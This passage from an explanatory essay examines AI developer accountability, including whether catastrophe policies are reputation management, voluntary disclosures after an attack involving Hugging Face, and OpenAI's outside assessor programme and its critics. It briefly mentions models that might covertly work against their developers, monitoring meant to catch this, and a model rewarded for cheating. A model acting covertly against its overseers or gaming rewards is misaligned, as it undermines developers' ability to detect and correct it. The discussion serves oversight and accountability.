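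A catastrophe policy may be a form of reputation management. It makes a company look responsible to regulators and business customers, and it may suggest to investors that the company's models are extraordinarily powerful. The public can rarely check whether the policy works, because the disaster it describes would almost certainly not happen in any given year even without the policy. A promise about flattery is riskier for the company, because outsiders can easily test it. A developer concerned mainly with its image would therefore have reason to promise more about rare disasters than about common faults.

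A company that sincerely feared catastrophe would publish much the same document as one interested only in appearances, so readers can't tell from the text alone whether a developer is sincere. Costly decisions are better evidence. When OpenAI held back a finished model, it gave up revenue that a company interested only in appearances would rather keep, although by then it also had lawsuits and politicians to consider.

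### Disclosure and outside assessors

Developers can reply that they already disclose much that embarrasses them. Anthropic voluntarily announced its three break-ins, and OpenAI voluntarily released estimates of how many users discuss suicide. Both disclosures are counterexamples to the claim that fear of bad press always keeps developers silent.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, however, Anthropic's announcement came about a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's admission set off a series of similar ones. An admission probably does less damage to a developer's reputation when a rival has just made a worse one. Silence is also riskier at such a time, because journalists and investigators have started looking. Voluntary disclosure may therefore be most common just after a scandal and become rarer as attention fades.

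Outside assessors could reduce the dependence on a company's own choices. In the week that California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will examine its work from the inside. Apollo Research will test whether selected models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

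ITPro reports that assessors will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These include copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Customers can only test the finished product, but an assessor who can see the training data might discover, before the model harms anyone, that OpenAI is rewarding it for cheating.

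Critics say the access is much narrower than OpenAI promised. Sam Altman spoke in September of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI also removes confidential information before the assessors publish.

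The restriction on employees is the most serious of these limits. An assessor can learn from source code how a monitor works, but not that a manager told staff to ignore its alerts. An employee who knows this may not want the company to hear about it before they talk to the assessor. OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

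OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the list. Some limits are reasonable, since outsiders who could read every message would see customers' secrets and private matters between staff. But an assessor who needs the company's permission to follow a lead can't offer as much assurance as one who doesn't.

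The programme also barely addresses who answers for everyday failures. Three of the four assignments concentrate on deceptive models, training and monitoring. Transluce might examine whether OpenAI's tests overlook flattery or bad advice to suicidal users, but the announced plans don't commit it to that. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, and ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. If so, the programme is better evidence of governments' influence over a developer than of customers' influence.
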